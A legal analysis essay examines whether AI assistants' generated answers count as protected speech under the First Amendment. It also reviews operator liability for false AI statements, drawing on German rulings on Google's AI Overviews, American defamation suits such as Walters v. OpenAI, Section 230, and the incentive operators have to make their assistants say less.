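Earlier disputes over newspapers, parades and search results concerned who could choose among material that people had created. An answer engine's model writes new sentences, and no employee of the operator reads them before the user does. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects such text. If it does, a state law controlling what an assistant says about abortion must pass one of the demanding tests for speech laws; otherwise, the law may need only a rational basis. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Branum, who favours protection, warns that without it a government could permit only output that recognises two genders.

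Defenders of protection make three arguments. The first is that the text expresses the operator's choices in picking training data, writing policies and building guardrails that stop the model from giving certain answers. The second is that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. The third and broadest is that words that communicate ideas are speech regardless of their source. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that current AI programs have no rights of their own. They base protection on the rights of the company that made the program and, more importantly, of its users, who read its output and use it to compose their own speech.

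### The operator's choices

An operator can shape a model's answers by selecting the text it learns from, training it further on examples of good and bad replies, writing instructions that accompany every question, and filtering its output. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, considers these choices as expressive as those of a newspaper editor or parade organiser. Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that developers build language models to be able to produce almost any statement, so a particular output does not communicate a message from the developer.

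Some parts of an answer reflect the operator's decisions more directly than others. An operator that tells its model never to endorse a candidate has decided what its assistant will say, and a law requiring endorsements would override that decision. If the same assistant calls a candidate's speech "combative", probably nobody at the company chose the word or formed the judgement behind it. The argument that an answer is the operator's editorial speech is therefore strongest where the operator has written an instruction covering the content the state wants to change.

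Justice Barrett raised this problem in a concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Moody*. She started with an easy case, in which people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them. The First Amendment protects their decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting on its own. Barrett was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to remove hateful posts. If a language model determines what counts as hateful, perhaps no person with First Amendment rights has decided to reject a particular view. She left the question open, and no other justice joined her concurrence.

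For an answer engine, much would depend on how specific the operator's instructions are. An instruction to prefer reliable sources leaves the meaning of "reliable" to the model. Instructions that rank peer-reviewed studies above press releases, and press releases above anonymous posts, leave much less to the model. Barthold argues that requiring a human choice behind each individual output is wrong in law and unworkable in practice. The practical objection has some force, because a court would have to trace a disputed sentence back through training whose effects even the operator cannot fully explain.

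Barrett also pointed out that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights. If executives in another country decide what an assistant may say, its operator may have no editorial right to assert in an American court, even if its American employees carry out the policy. The rights of the assistant's American users would then matter much more.

### The San Jose ruling on blocking and recommending

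The majority in *Moody* had its own reservation about feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. That reservation became central when Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenged California's limits on personalised feeds for children. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, had already refused a request by the trade association NetChoice to block the same limits. The court placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express the platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them, so each company had to bring evidence about its own feed. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect every feed of outside content it offers.

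Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, found that the companies had not shown that their feeds express their own editorial judgement. Meta's system predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the predictions into one score. That score can fill a feed with cat videos without anyone at Meta having formed a view about cats. Davila called the result a mirror of users' own perceived interests. The companies replied that their engineers had set the goals and monitored the systems. Davila answered that editorial judgement consists in deciding what fills the feed, and that choosing a goal such as engagement leaves that decision to the algorithm.

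Davila treated rules against hate speech or nudity differently from personalisation. People wrote those rules based on moral judgements, and the platforms apply them before personalisation begins. He concluded that a court can separate the two steps, and that California's law restricts only personalisation.

This separation is open to challenge. The feeds that *Moody* protected also select posts mostly by users' interests and past activity, and all three companies in San Jose have content standards, so the majority's reservation does not clearly cover them. Davila reasoned that some moderation does not make the whole feed expressive. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court* also notes that *Moody* leaves unclear how to treat one algorithm that both follows users' tastes and enforces a platform's rules.

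Techdirt also criticizes the ruling, noting that Barrett wrote without thorough briefing on recommendation algorithms, so her questions are weak support for a decision that the algorithms receive no protection. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), Calvert objects that minors lose an efficient way to find lawful content they enjoy. Davila's decision is preliminary, and he acknowledged that further facts could show that the limits are unconstitutional. Later in August he refused to suspend the limits while the Ninth Circuit considers the companies' appeals, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

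The ruling applies to only part of what an answer engine does. California's law covers feeds of media that users generate or share, so it does not reach a newly written answer. The reasoning also fits such answers poorly, because a language model cannot answer a question about vaccines without processing what its sources say, whereas a platform can recommend a cat video from viewing statistics alone. The reasoning probably does fit saved memories. If an assistant leads with conservative outlets because the user has preferred them before, a court that followed Davila could treat that choice as a reflection of the user, while still protecting the operator's written standards for sources.

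Courts have also disagreed about TikTok. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking challenge to her. The court relied on *Moody* to treat the recommendations as TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not protect them. The court added that the result might have been different if the girl had found the videos by searching. In July 2025 a New Hampshire state court avoided much of the speech question. It let the state's suit against TikTok proceed because the claims concerned allegedly dangerous features of the app, not the information in the videos.

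Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* warns that, because of the San Jose ruling, a platform that loses Section 230 protection for its recommendations may not gain First Amendment protection for them in return. The operator of an answer engine runs a similar risk. One court could hold the operator responsible for an answer as its own statement, and another could find that the answer isn't the operator's expression and so isn't protected.

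### The user's right to receive an answer

An operator can also defend an answer by relying on the rights of the person who asked for it. A federal statute required the Post Office to hold back foreign communist propaganda, such as the Chinese magazine *Peking Review* sent to Corliss Lamont, until the addressee returned a card requesting it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights, so the Court did not have to decide whether the Chinese publisher had any. By analogy, it would not matter that a language model has no such rights.

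In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court applied the principle to commerce. Consumers had challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, and the Court held that the First Amendment protected their interest in the information. Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer a possible objection that users are entitled only to whatever the state lets operators produce. In that case, Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proving that he knew what was in it. The Court reversed the conviction because booksellers facing that risk would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. An operator that fears liability for any error may likewise make its assistant refuse whole subjects.

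But people had written the material in all of these cases, and the Court in *Virginia Pharmacy* observed that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker." If Salib is right that nobody communicates through a model's output, a user may have no speech to receive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) does not treat the fact that AI is not human as decisive, and he considers listeners' rights crucial when the state restricts AI output because of its viewpoint. But he says the question of whether people have a First Amendment right to hear or read something from AI is unanswered.

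Even Barthold acknowledges that the precedents have limits. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protected a man who kept obscene films at home, partly because of the privacy of the home. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court recognised that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, but let the government keep him out of the country.

Two trial judges have recently considered the argument. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway allowed a chatbot company to assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young male customers. She still required the company to show that the chatbot's output was speech. Judge Davila, in San Jose, rejected the argument partly because children could still search for any video that their feeds no longer recommended. That reasoning would not help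 a state that banned certain answers, because users cannot search for an answer that the assistant is forbidden to write.

A right that belongs to the user does little to help an operator defend practices that mislead the user. The Court in *Virginia Pharmacy* valued price advertising because it helps people make informed decisions, and it left states free to restrict false or misleading advertisements. A law that makes an assistant disclose that an internet provider paid for a recommendation gives the user more information, while a law that forbids the assistant to mention a lawful provider gives the user less, and a reason to object. This argument does not help a website that the operator leaves out unless users have a right to make the operator include it, which these cases do not establish.

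### Output as speech whatever its source

The broadest argument for protection is based on the words in the answer. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Chatbots also produce dialogue, and their answers can contain the same ideas as a book.

Character Technologies, whose users talk with chatbots that play characters, made a similar comparison in *Garcia*. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide. The defendants asked for dismissal, citing earlier cases in which courts had rejected claims that films, games and other media caused a death. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* found extensive support for their account of those cases.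 Garcia argued that speech requires an intention to convey a message, which a language model does not have. The company called the output "pure speech", for which a court need not look for a particular message, as the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case* explains.

On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the suit continue. She accepted that the test for symbolic conduct, such as burning a flag, was not the right one for words. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had listed similar media without explaining what made the chatbot's words expressive. In her concurrence, Barrett had contrasted an algorithm that carries out people's decisions with an AI tool that makes its own, and Conway thought the chatbot was closer to the AI tool.

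Conway postponed deciding whether the app's output is protected speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, goes further than she did by listing among the decision's takeaways that the output is not protected. Conway also limited the product liability claims to defects in the app, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, and excluded claims based on the ideas the app expressed. A plaintiff may therefore avoid the speech question by challenging an answer engine's design, but probably cannot avoid it if the claim concerns the content of an answer.

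The free-speech organisation FIRE asked for a prompt appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway had presumed the output was not expressive and had failed to consider everyone whose rights were at stake. FIRE also sees the ruling as a break with a tradition of protecting new media as strongly as the printing press. The American Enterprise Institute objected that Barrett had been discussing tools that sort other people's posts, whereas *Garcia* concerned text that a chatbot composed. That reading of Barrett is accurate, but her concern still applies, because if it matters whether a person chose to exclude a post, it should matter at least as much whether a person chose the words of an answer. According to Barthold, the case later settled, so the order did not produce the appellate guidance FIRE wanted.

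Some opponents of First Amendment protection draw an analogy to copyright law. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in *Garcia* that output generated by statistical methods lacks human intent, and that the First Amendment should exclude it just as copyright law does. The analogy is weak because the two areas of law have different purposes. For example, copyright does not cover bare facts, but the First Amendment usually prevents the state from forbidding a newspaper to print them.

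Tim Wu's *Machine Speech* (2013) distinguishes speech products from communication tools. Speech products, such as newspapers and video games, carry a speaker's ideas or content that someone has deliberately curated. Communication tools carry other people's messages or perform a task for the user, and Wu found that courts tend to leave them outside the First Amendment. An AI assistant resembles a tool when it looks up broadband prices and an essayist when it discusses whether a war was just. The same assistant does both, sometimes within one reply, so a court would have to classify the disputed passage instead of the product.

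Even if an operator won this argument completely, it would not be immune. As Sunstein explains, libel, false commercial advertising and criminal solicitation remain unprotected when AI produces them. A legislature can target these categories individually, but Sunstein thinks a law that simply banned AI from producing any unprotected speech might be unconstitutionally vague, because the boundaries of protection are so complicated.

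Other chatbot cases have had mixed results. In the same month as *Garcia*, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* (2025) interprets a Georgia ruling as suggesting that chatbot output could be expressive speech. In April 2026, a California state judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order restricted one user's access and did not control what ChatGPT could say to anyone else.

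The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI responded that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect the company. A ruling on that argument would be more relevant to answer engines than *Garcia* is, because the case concerns a general-purpose assistant and not a fictional character.

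### Three assistants under the same law

Suppose a state orders AI assistants to answer questions about elections only from the candidates' official statements, and a user asks whose tax plan would be best for a family with two children. The strength of the constitutional objection to the order depends on how the assistant works.

| Assistant | Operator's choices | User's right to receive | Output as speech |
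|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a written policy on political balance | Strong, since the law overrides the policy | Plausible, but untested for machine-written text | Undecided |
| Tuned only for engagement | Weak, since no content policy exists | Plausible, but untested for machine-written text | Undecided |
| Quotes sources word for word | Depends on how it selects passages | Strong, since people wrote the passages | Clear, but the words are the sources' speech |

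The first operator's policy tells the model to include independent analyses and to give the main candidates similar space. The state's order would replace these choices with its own, much as Texas tried to replace Facebook's. The operator's position would be weaker if the policy said only "be balanced", because the model would then decide what balance requires, which would raise Barrett's question. The state could not justify its order by claiming its version of balance is better, since *Moody* rejects that reason for overriding a private speaker.

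The operator of the engagement-tuned assistant has no such policy to defend. It could still argue that the San Jose ruling does not apply, because its model writes sentences about tax plans rather than merely passing on videos. It would then have to rely on the argument that output is speech whatever its source, or on the rights of its users. The state would have a much better case if it banned tuning for engagement without regulating the content of answers. The assistant could still discuss any plan and cite any source, and Davila's reasoning would support the law.

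The assistant that quotes might show a paragraph from a newspaper's analysis of the two plans. The journalist who wrote it is the "willing speaker" that *Virginia Pharmacy* requires, so the user has a conventional right to read it. The operator's own claim depends on how it selects passages. If it applies written standards for choosing sources, it resembles the platforms in *Moody*. If it returns whichever passage best matches the words of the question, a court might treat it as a conduit for other people's speech. Either way, a court could strike down the ban on quoting the newspaper without deciding whether a language model's own sentences are speech.

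## Applying the publisher model: liability for what the assistant says

An operator that wins an editor's freedom for its assistant's answers also takes on an editor's liability for them. German courts applied that liability to Google's AI features in 2026, and American courts face the same issue under defamation law and Section 230. Under the publisher model, an operator can be liable for what its assistant says but seldom for what it leaves out, so the operator can usually reduce its risk by having the assistant say less.

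### The Munich judgment

A regional court in Munich decided LG München I (2026) on 28 May 2026 under case number 26 O 869/26. The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When a user typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview. In an English translation, Munich Regional Court I (2026), the overview began by affirming that the shop "is known for dubious business practices". It also claimed that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid and kept changing its names and web addresses. A second overview six days later added that the shop sent bills based on phone calls that had never happened.

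Google's model had mixed up two businesses. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still returned similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

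Under German law, the victim of an unlawful statement can demand that whoever is responsible stop, without having to prove fault. A company is directly responsible for statements it makes itself, but has a lighter duty when it only helps people find someone else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, gave search engines this lighter duty because they cannot investigate every page they list. They have to act only when someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule covered AI Overviews.

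The Munich court disagreed because it considered the overview Google's own statement. An ordinary results page shows links and short extracts. The overview answered "yes" to the question the search implied, sorted the accusations under headings that no source had used, and advised customers what to do. Google had introduced the model, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to answer for the output. The court gave most weight to the fact that the overviews made claims found in none of the linked pages. No linked page connected the publisher with the other company or accused it of switching names.

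The court also thought the reasons for sparing search engines from liability were weaker for overviews. Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting their authors. People need a search engine to find anything on the web, but they can manage without an overview. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no support for this. An earlier ruling on autocomplete did not help Google either, because autocomplete only suggests a question, while the overview supplied an answer.

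Google also argued that users can check the linked sources and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold a newspaper liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview also made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check every link. Pew's finding that users rarely click a cited source supports the court's view of how people read.

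The court was also concerned about who else the publisher could have sued. Neither the law firm nor the other linked websites had written anything false about the publisher. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the victim of a less obvious one could not stop anyone from repeating it. Victims would face the same problem whenever a model combines two accurate pages into one false claim.

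The court classed the accusation of dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim, but still banned it. Google could invoke the constitutional freedom of expression despite being a foreign company. The court gave Google's interest little weight, however, because an algorithm had produced the opinion, nobody at Google held it, and the overview was mainly a commercial service in the court's view. The opinion also depended on a false claim of a link with the other company. An American court might well reason differently, since the court in Search King's suit gave full constitutional protection to a PageRank score, which also came from an algorithm.

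Google had to show that the factual claims that seriously damaged the publisher's reputation were true. It pointed to customer complaints on review sites about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court held that reviews by unknown users are no proof that their allegations are true, and that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. This part of the judgment applies to far more than invented claims. Even where a review supported the substance of a sentence, the court treated the sentence as Google's because Google's model had reworded it.

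The publisher lost on two points. The overview had said that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publisher had not disproved it. The publisher also objected to a general claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way. The court could not find that claim in either text, and it refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw. German law covers an unstated claim only when the claim is factual and the text forces the reader to infer it.

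The court issued an interim injunction, which applies while the dispute continues. Google must not repeat the listed claims and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court declined to limit the order to Germany. It issued the injunction even though the overview had since changed, because Google had not made a binding promise not to repeat the claims and could not rule out that the model would produce them again. Complying with such an order is harder than taking down a page, because the operator has to prevent the model from regenerating a claim whenever someone asks.

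The court left open when an operator's duty to check a statement begins, although newspapers widely reported the judgment as making Google liable for everything in its AI Overviews. In paragraph 45, the court suggested that the duty might begin only when someone points out that the statement may be unlawful. It did not have to decide, because the publisher had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The court did reject the other half of the search-engine rule, under which only obvious violations count, so an operator that receives a complaint must look into it even if the error is not obvious.

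Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Connor reported for Deutsche Welle in June that the ruling was not yet final. An appeal goes to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and German procedure allows no further appeal in interim injunction cases. The Federal Court of Justice can therefore rule on AI Overviews only if this dispute goes to a full trial or another case reaches it.

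### The Berlin judgment and where the line runs

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat text from the same Google feature as Google's own. In LG Berlin II (2026), case 52 O 62/26, a company from a perfume group claimed that Google was infringing its trade marks in answers about "Duftzwillinge", cheaper perfumes that imitate the scent of famous brands. When users asked for imitations of a particular perfume, AI Overviews and Google's chatbot-style AI Mode listed sellers and linked to their shops. Sponsored products sometimes appeared above the text.

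A company infringes a trade mark under EU law only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that Google had not done so. In the court's view, a reasonably attentive user would see the text as merely a new format for search results, in which a model summarises what other websites say, and would not suppose that Google sold the perfumes or vouched for them. The court also found that Google did not need to add a disclaimer, and that it neither steered the text's content nor influenced the choice of sources.

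That last finding is the weakest part of the judgment. Google applies stricter standards to sources on health and money, so it does influence which sources its model uses, at least on some subjects. The Berlin court relied on what the parties told it, and the perfume company offered no evidence that the answers favoured Google's advertisers. A claimant who could show such a pattern would have a much better case. The court rejected an unfair competition claim for a similar reason. Google earned nothing from the links in the text and had no contract with the sellers to mention them, so any extra sales were only a side effect.

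The Berlin case also left out the issue on which Google was weakest in Munich, because the perfume company said expressly that it was not complaining about Google's failure to act after learning of infringements by others. It wanted the brand names removed from the answers whatever the source.

Both courts asked how an ordinary user would understand the text. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, finds them compatible and concludes that an operator is more likely to be liable the more its answer reads as an independent, evaluative statement and the further it departs from its sources. Both cases concerned AI Overviews, so the relationship between the text and its sources is a better guide to liability than format alone. The Berlin answers reported what the linked shops were offering, while the Munich answers contained accusations against a business that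 were not on any linked page.

In the case of the household choosing an internet provider, the line protects an answer that says three linked companies offer a certain speed, but not one that says a company bills people after they cancel when no linked page contains the claim. The courts have not settled how to treat an accurate summary of harsh reviews. It would be a search result under the Berlin court's reasoning but could be Google's own accusation under the Munich court's. The Berlin ruling concerned trade marks, so a court hearing a defamation claim could decline to follow it without disagreeing with it.

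In an earlier case, plastic surgeons asked a Frankfurt court to stop an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The court dismissed the application in September 2025 because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. Courts may therefore judge an answer by its overall meaning, in which case an operator may not be liable for an imprecise phrase that the next sentence corrects.

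*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order of 24 September 2026 by a court in Aachen, the first German court known to have extended the Munich reasoning to AI Mode. A doctor had recently left his post as a professor at a university hospital. Anyone who searched for his name together with the German word for being released from one's duties read that his employer had suspended him, that a court had convicted him of a crime and that he had been involved in several employment cases. These statements were about another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he found out, and his lawyer wrote again in September, but Google declined to act. The court banned the statements less than four weeks after the doctor's first letter, and remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had put his objections to its own AI.

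Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The Munich and Aachen cases were easy tests of that theory because in both the victim had complained and Google had failed to correct the text. Neither court had to decide whether an operator is responsible for an error that nobody has reported.

### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

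In the United States, an operator's first defence is that the words are not its own, because Section 230 protects it only from liability for other people's information. Long before language models existed, courts had to decide how much a service can add to that information before it becomes a provider of it too.

The leading test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (Ninth Circuit, 2008). Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to filter listings, allegedly in breach of housing discrimination law. The court held that a website loses its protection if it "materially contributes" to what makes the content unlawful. Requiring the discriminatory answers was a material contribution, but providing an empty box for further comments was not, even though some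 users filled it with discriminatory remarks. Correcting a user's spelling would not count either, but removing the word "not" from a sentence so that it became defamatory would.

Two later cases help operators. When Colin O'Kroley searched for his name, Google showed an extract with the words "indecency with a child" just before it. The phrase belonged to a different case listed on the same page. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because automatically shortening a page is a traditional editorial function. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), locksmiths complained that Google's maps displayed scammers who had invented local addresses. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that turning the scammers' information into pins on a map did not make Google its co-author.

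An operator can argue that its model does the same with text, turning website content into a more convenient form. The argument is strong for a sentence that repeats a source faithfully. If a newspaper has written that a company cheated its customers and the assistant paraphrases it, the accusation came from the newspaper, and the assistant has added nothing to what makes it unlawful. The argument fails for a claim that no source contains, because no other provider supplied it. The extract in O'Kroley misled readers by placing two true fragments side by side, but every word in it came from the website. In the Munich case, the model wrote a new sentence that linked two businesses.

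At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI that writes poetry or polemics, because this goes beyond picking, choosing or digesting other people's content. The remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case without interpreting the statute. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. Their view has some value as commentary, but courts interpret the text that Congress passed.

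Section 230 therefore gives American operators a reason to quote sources directly. Suppose a local paper reports that a roofing company kept customers' deposits. If the assistant shows the paper's sentence in quotation marks, Section 230 very probably protects the operator even if the report is wrong. Protection is less certain if the assistant paraphrases the sentence, and less certain still if it concludes that the company is dishonest. A newspaper that printed the same quotation on paper would be liable for it, so an operator whose assistant quotes can avoid a publisher's liability while claiming a publisher's freedom to choose which passage to show.

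### American defamation suits and the fault standard

If Section 230 does not apply, the claimant must still prove defamation. This typically requires a false statement of fact about the claimant, communicated to at least one other person, that harms the claimant's reputation and for which the defendant is at fault. The First Amendment sets the degree of fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed it, public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) allows states to require less of private individuals, but still at least negligence when the subject is of public concern.

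Actual malice is hard to apply to a machine. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper had articles in its own files that would have exposed the errors in an advertisement it printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for the advertisement had to know of the falsity themselves. Until someone complains about an assistant's answer, usually nobody at the company could have the required state of mind. An employee who reads a complaint and leaves the claim in circulation, however, knows what the assistant is saying and has been told why it is wrong.

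*Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, shows how many obstacles a claimant can meet. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who writes about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarised passages he pasted in from the complaint. When he supplied only a link, it first said that it could not open the link, then invented a complaint in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Riehl soon established that the story was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

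The judge gave three independent reasons for rejecting the claim. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warning that it could not open the link, OpenAI had disclosed in its terms that the system makes mistakes, and he had the real complaint at hand. Second, Walters failed to prove fault. He counted as a public figure, and he could not show even negligence, because OpenAI had presented unrebutted evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. The judge refused to infer negligence merely because OpenAI had released a model known to produce false statements, an inference that would have turned negligence into strict liability. Third, Walters conceded that he had lost nothing, and he could not recover punitive damages under Georgia law because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

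The reasoning about disclaimers depends on unusual facts. Riehl was a journalist who had the original document and had just watched the system fail to open the link. Someone who reads a confidently worded paragraph above their search results gets no such warning. American courts also generally hold that a speaker cannot escape liability by calling an accusation a rumour, and a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives the reader no more reason to doubt one sentence than another. A specific warning next to the claim, such as a statement that no linked page confirms it, would be a better defence, although an operator that could produce such a warning could also leave the claim out.

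*Wolf River Electric v. Google* involves something closer to an ordinary search. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, says that AI Overviews told users the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts and cited the search results as the reason, and it claims losses of more than $100 million. It sued in Minnesota state court in 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back without deciding who was right.

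Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to customers who read the claim and apparently acted on it. It may have more trouble with the standard of fault. A private individual in Minnesota must prove negligence, but in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985) the state's supreme court required companies to prove actual malice against media defendants when the subject is of legitimate public interest. Alleged fraud by a solar company probably qualifies. Google would then have a reason to call itself a media defendant, but doing so would concede that it publishes its overviews. Google could instead say that the text belongs to other websites and rely on Section 230.

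Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over false claims by its AI that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. He alleges that its models invented criminal accusations against him, including sexual assault, and backed them with links to news stories that did not exist. He also alleges that this continued after he complained. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had not identified anyone misled by the output and that people can prompt a model into saying almost anything.

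Starbuck is a public figure and has to prove actual malice, so *Starbuck v. Google* depends on whether repeated complaints are enough to show that Google knew the statements were false. If they are, an American operator has roughly the duty that the Munich court considered in paragraph 45. Google will probably answer that knowing a model sometimes defames a person is different from knowing that a particular new sentence is false. Volokh defends First Amendment protection for AI output, but he has argued that a company can be liable for repetitions of a specific false accusation if it learns that its model is producing the accusation and does nothing to block it.

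| Issue | Munich judgment | *Walters v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| How the court read the text | As a complete statement that users had no reason to check | In context, including warnings and what this reader knew |
| Fault | Not required for an order to stop | At least negligence, or actual malice for a public figure |
| Notice | Publisher complained twice, so the court left its necessity open | Walters never asked for a correction |
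| Proof of truth | Google had to prove damaging factual claims true | Claimants usually have to prove falsity |
| Remedy | Ban on repeating the claims, with fines for breaches | Damages, of which the court awarded none |

The German rule is less severe than its lack of a fault requirement suggests, because the operator's first penalty is an order to stop, and damages do require fault. An American claimant has more to prove but may win a very large sum, such as the one Wolf River demands.

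### Harm that defamation law does not reach

Defamation law protects the people an answer is about, not the user who relies on it. American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for bad information in general.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked mushrooms using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate them, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They blamed the book's descriptions and sued its American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its authors are right. The court feared that the threat of liability would discourage people from sharing ideas and theories. It also refused to require a warning, because the publisher could not know what to warn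 about without checking the whole book.

The decision would help an operator if a user asked which mushrooms are safe and the assistant relied on a mistaken website. But two parts of the reasoning would help the user. Putnam had no duty to investigate because someone else had written the book, whereas an answer engine's model generates its own text. The court also distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. An assistant that identifies a mushroom from a user's photograph seems closer to these tools than to an encyclopedia.

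Even if a court accepted these distinctions, they concern wrong statements rather than omissions. If an assistant accurately described how to cook a mushroom but did not mention a poisonous lookalike, a user under the publisher model would have to show that the operator had a duty to say more, which newspapers do not have to their readers.

Defamation law covers an omission that turns true facts into a false accusation. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), a newspaper reported that a woman had found her husband at the home of Ruth Nichols and then shot Nichols. The report left out that Nichols's own husband and two neighbours had been sitting with them. Tennessee's supreme court held that the newspaper could be liable, because the accurate details implied an affair. An assistant that reports a businessman's arrest but omits his acquittal runs the same risk. It does not run that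 risk if it omits the businessman altogether or leaves his company out of a list of recommended suppliers.

### Why silence can be the cheapest answer

Suppose a user asks about a roofing company, and the assistant has found signs that the company takes deposits and disappears. To use invented numbers, a warning is 95% likely to be true, and if it is false, the roofer loses $100,000 in business and can recover it from the operator. The expected cost of giving the warning is 5% of $100,000, or $5,000, while the operator earns two cents from the answer. Even if 10,000 people ask the same question and the roofer's loss stays the same, the operator earns only $200, so it would have to be 99.8% sure the warning was true to break even.

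Users would be much better off with the warning. Suppose 100 of those 10,000 people would otherwise each lose a $3,000 deposit. The warning saves them $300,000 if it is true, or $285,000 on average given the 5% chance of error. The operator receives none of this saving, but must pay if the warning is false. Because it owes nothing for staying silent, making it pay for every error gives it a reason to withhold warnings even when they would do far more good than harm.

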